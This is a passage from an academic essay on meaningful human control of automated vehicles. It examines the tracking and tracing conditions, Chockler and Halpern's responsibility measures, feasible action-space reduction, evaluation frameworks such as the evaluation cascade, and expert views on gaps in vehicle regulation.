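Control plausibly comes in degrees, since one car can respond to more reasons, or respond more reliably, than another. It can still have a minimum even if it has no maximum, just as driving tests have a pass mark although driving skill has no obvious upper limit. A regulator who must approve or reject a vehicle needs such a minimum, and so does anyone who thinks that people lose responsibility when their control falls too low.

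The argument from conflict also wrongly equates satisfying reasons with tracking them. When a driver wants to pass and a cyclist needs room, no behaviour fully satisfies both, but a car can still do what the reasons support on balance. If it does so in all 1,000 situations of a test, it tracks the reasons perfectly within that test, even though many drivers did not get to pass. A score of 100% is therefore possible for a given variation set, even if no test could cover every situation.

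Comparing levels of control also involves value judgements. If a software update makes a car gentler with cyclists but slower for passengers, judging whether control has increased overall requires deciding how much each change matters.

### Measures of causal responsibility

Other researchers have put numbers on responsibility directly, but they measure something different from tracking. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of an event for an outcome as

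$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where *N* is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome would depend on that event. If the event is not a cause at all, the degree is 0.

Their main example is a vote between two candidates. If the winner gets 6 votes and the loser 5, switching any one of the winning votes would change the result. No other change is necessary, so *N* is 0 and each of the six voters has degree 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch, making the vote 6 to 5, before one voter's choice became decisive. *N* is then 5, and each voter has degree 1/6.

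These degrees are not shares of a whole, since those of the six voters in the close election add up to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) says the measure "does not act like probability at all". According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), it matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility someone should expect to have given what they know. In a firing squad of ten, one marksman has live bullets, and none of them knows who it is. The one with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. Blame comes closer than responsibility to the knowledge that the tracing condition requires. But Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the available alternative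 actions out of their definitions, though they consider both necessary for moral questions.

Suppose two cars each hit a cyclist, and braking would have prevented both collisions. The measure assigns the failure to brake a degree of 1 in each case. Yet the cars may differ greatly in tracking, since one may ignore cyclists everywhere while the other responds to them in every situation except this one.

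A second measure, feasible action-space reduction, comes from Delft and concerns movement in shared space. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023) introduced it with the idea that one road user influences another by reducing the moves open to them. For an actor *i* and an affected person *j*, the measure is

$$\text{FeAR}_{i,j} = \frac{n_j^{\text{expected}} - n_j^{\text{actual}}}{n_j^{\text{expected}} + \epsilon}$$

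Here *n*<sub>j</sub> is the number of moves that *j* could make without a collision. The "expected" value assumes that *i* acted as people expect, and the "actual" value is based on what *i* did. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If a cyclist would have had 10 collision-free moves and a car's action leaves 6, the result is about 0.4.

The individual measure fails when two actors block the same moves. If two vans both block those four moves, changing what one van does frees none of them, so each van scores 0. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, therefore change the actions of a whole group at once. Together, the vans score 0.4. They also provide an algorithm that ranks actors in tiers, starting with those who restrict someone alone or in a small group and continuing with those whose influence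 appears only once the others have acted. (Their paper prints the function that keeps individual scores between −1 and 1 with its minimum and maximum swapped, so that it would always return −1.)

The result depends on what people expect of each actor. In the simulations, everyone is expected to stay still, so a car driving lawfully in its own lane counts as restricting a cyclist if it blocks a move the cyclist could have made had the car stayed still. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends the measure beyond grids and shows that it is sensitive to these expectations. The extended version can also assess planned movements in advance, so a planner could use it to avoid restricting others.

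Testing tracking involves changing the reasons and observing what the vehicle does, whereas calculating this measure involves changing the vehicle's action and counting what other people could still do. The calculation includes no human reasons apart from the expectations, and it can assign causal responsibility to a robot, which cannot be morally responsible. A model of tracking could still use it to measure one reason, the cyclist's interest in having room to manoeuvre.

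### Frameworks without equations

Several frameworks help people examine control without modelling tracking. The evaluation cascade, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues use for the tracing condition, comes closest to a calculation. Assessors rate everyone involved from 0 to 5 on four aspects: operational control, human involvement, understanding of the system, and awareness of moral responsibility. They keep the highest rating anyone received for each aspect, and the lowest of these four is the final score. A car that either a human or its own system could drive received 5, 4, 2 and 2, so its final score was 2.

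Taking the lowest score avoids the main flaw of the sum in the 2020 model, but the highest ratings for different aspects can come from different people. Suppose a weapon's programmers score 5 for understanding and 1 for awareness of responsibility, while its commanders score 1 and 5. The cascade keeps both fives, so the result shows no problem in these two aspects, although nobody has both the understanding and the awareness that tracing requires. Assessors could fix this by finding each person's lowest score first and then taking the highest of those, which is 1 in this example.

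Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties for designers to aim at:

- an explicit moral operational design domain
- compatible representations, so that people and machines understand each other's abilities and limits
- enough ability and authority for people to act on their responsibility
- explicit links between what the machine does and decisions by people who know they are responsible.

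Under the third property, a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A driver whom the car alerts at the last second has the authority to steer but not the ability to prevent a crash. Nobody has supplied a common scale for responsibility, authority and ability, but the ordering is useful without one because such mismatches are often obvious. The fourth property would require designers to record the decisions behind a machine's behaviour, which its proposers admit may demand more than the original tracing condition.

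The integrated proximity framework of Calvert and colleagues adds an account of how control can improve. A driver or a car may learn from a near miss, or someone further removed from the driving may intervene, as when a manufacturer updates the software after a crash. Such interventions are important for tracking because they allow a new law or a public complaint to affect the car. Learning on the road is less certain to help. A car could learn that cyclists move aside when it drives close behind them, which would make it faster but less responsive to their reasons.

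*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) generalises this approach to any autonomous system. It sets out nine principles, including having backup systems and involving a broad range of people in design, and provides a diagram of who can influence the machine. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture than tracing and that someone must define and validate the relevant reasons for each system, but thinks the framework lays the foundation for doing this easily. That seems too optimistic, since the mathematical models have had most trouble with defining and validating the reasons. The diagram can help a designer notice that nobody consulted cyclists, but it can't determine how much room a vehicle should give them.

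### What regulation lacks

Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, report on a workshop with 11 experts from universities, applied research, industry and government. The participants said that existing policies are often vague and that regulators interpret them differently. They found no clear legal guidance on how to build meaningful human control into a vehicle or assess it. They also thought that driving tests fail to prepare people to supervise automation, and that it is unrealistic to expect the driver of a level 3 car to intervene when necessary. They added that naming someone as legally liable does not show that the person is really responsible.

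The 11 invited participants broadly agreed on these points, but they cannot represent the whole field. The article, published in February 2025, also does not compare the laws of particular countries. Its criticisms are most useful as a list of what to check in current rules.

Several proposals concern change over time. Participants wanted continuing assessment of drivers, and safety certification that covers software updates as well as the original vehicle. Calvert and Zgonnikov add that regulators can no longer certify drivers and vehicles separately, and that they now have to evaluate how a vehicle behaves, which they did not have to do when a trained human made all the decisions.

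A formal test of tracking could help regulators check software updates. A regulator could run the old and new software through a fixed variation set and examine every situation in which the behaviour changed. If a car that used to drop back from a nervous cyclist now stays close, the regulator would see this before the update reached the road. The comparison needs no overall score, but someone still has to decide which situations to include and which changes are acceptable.
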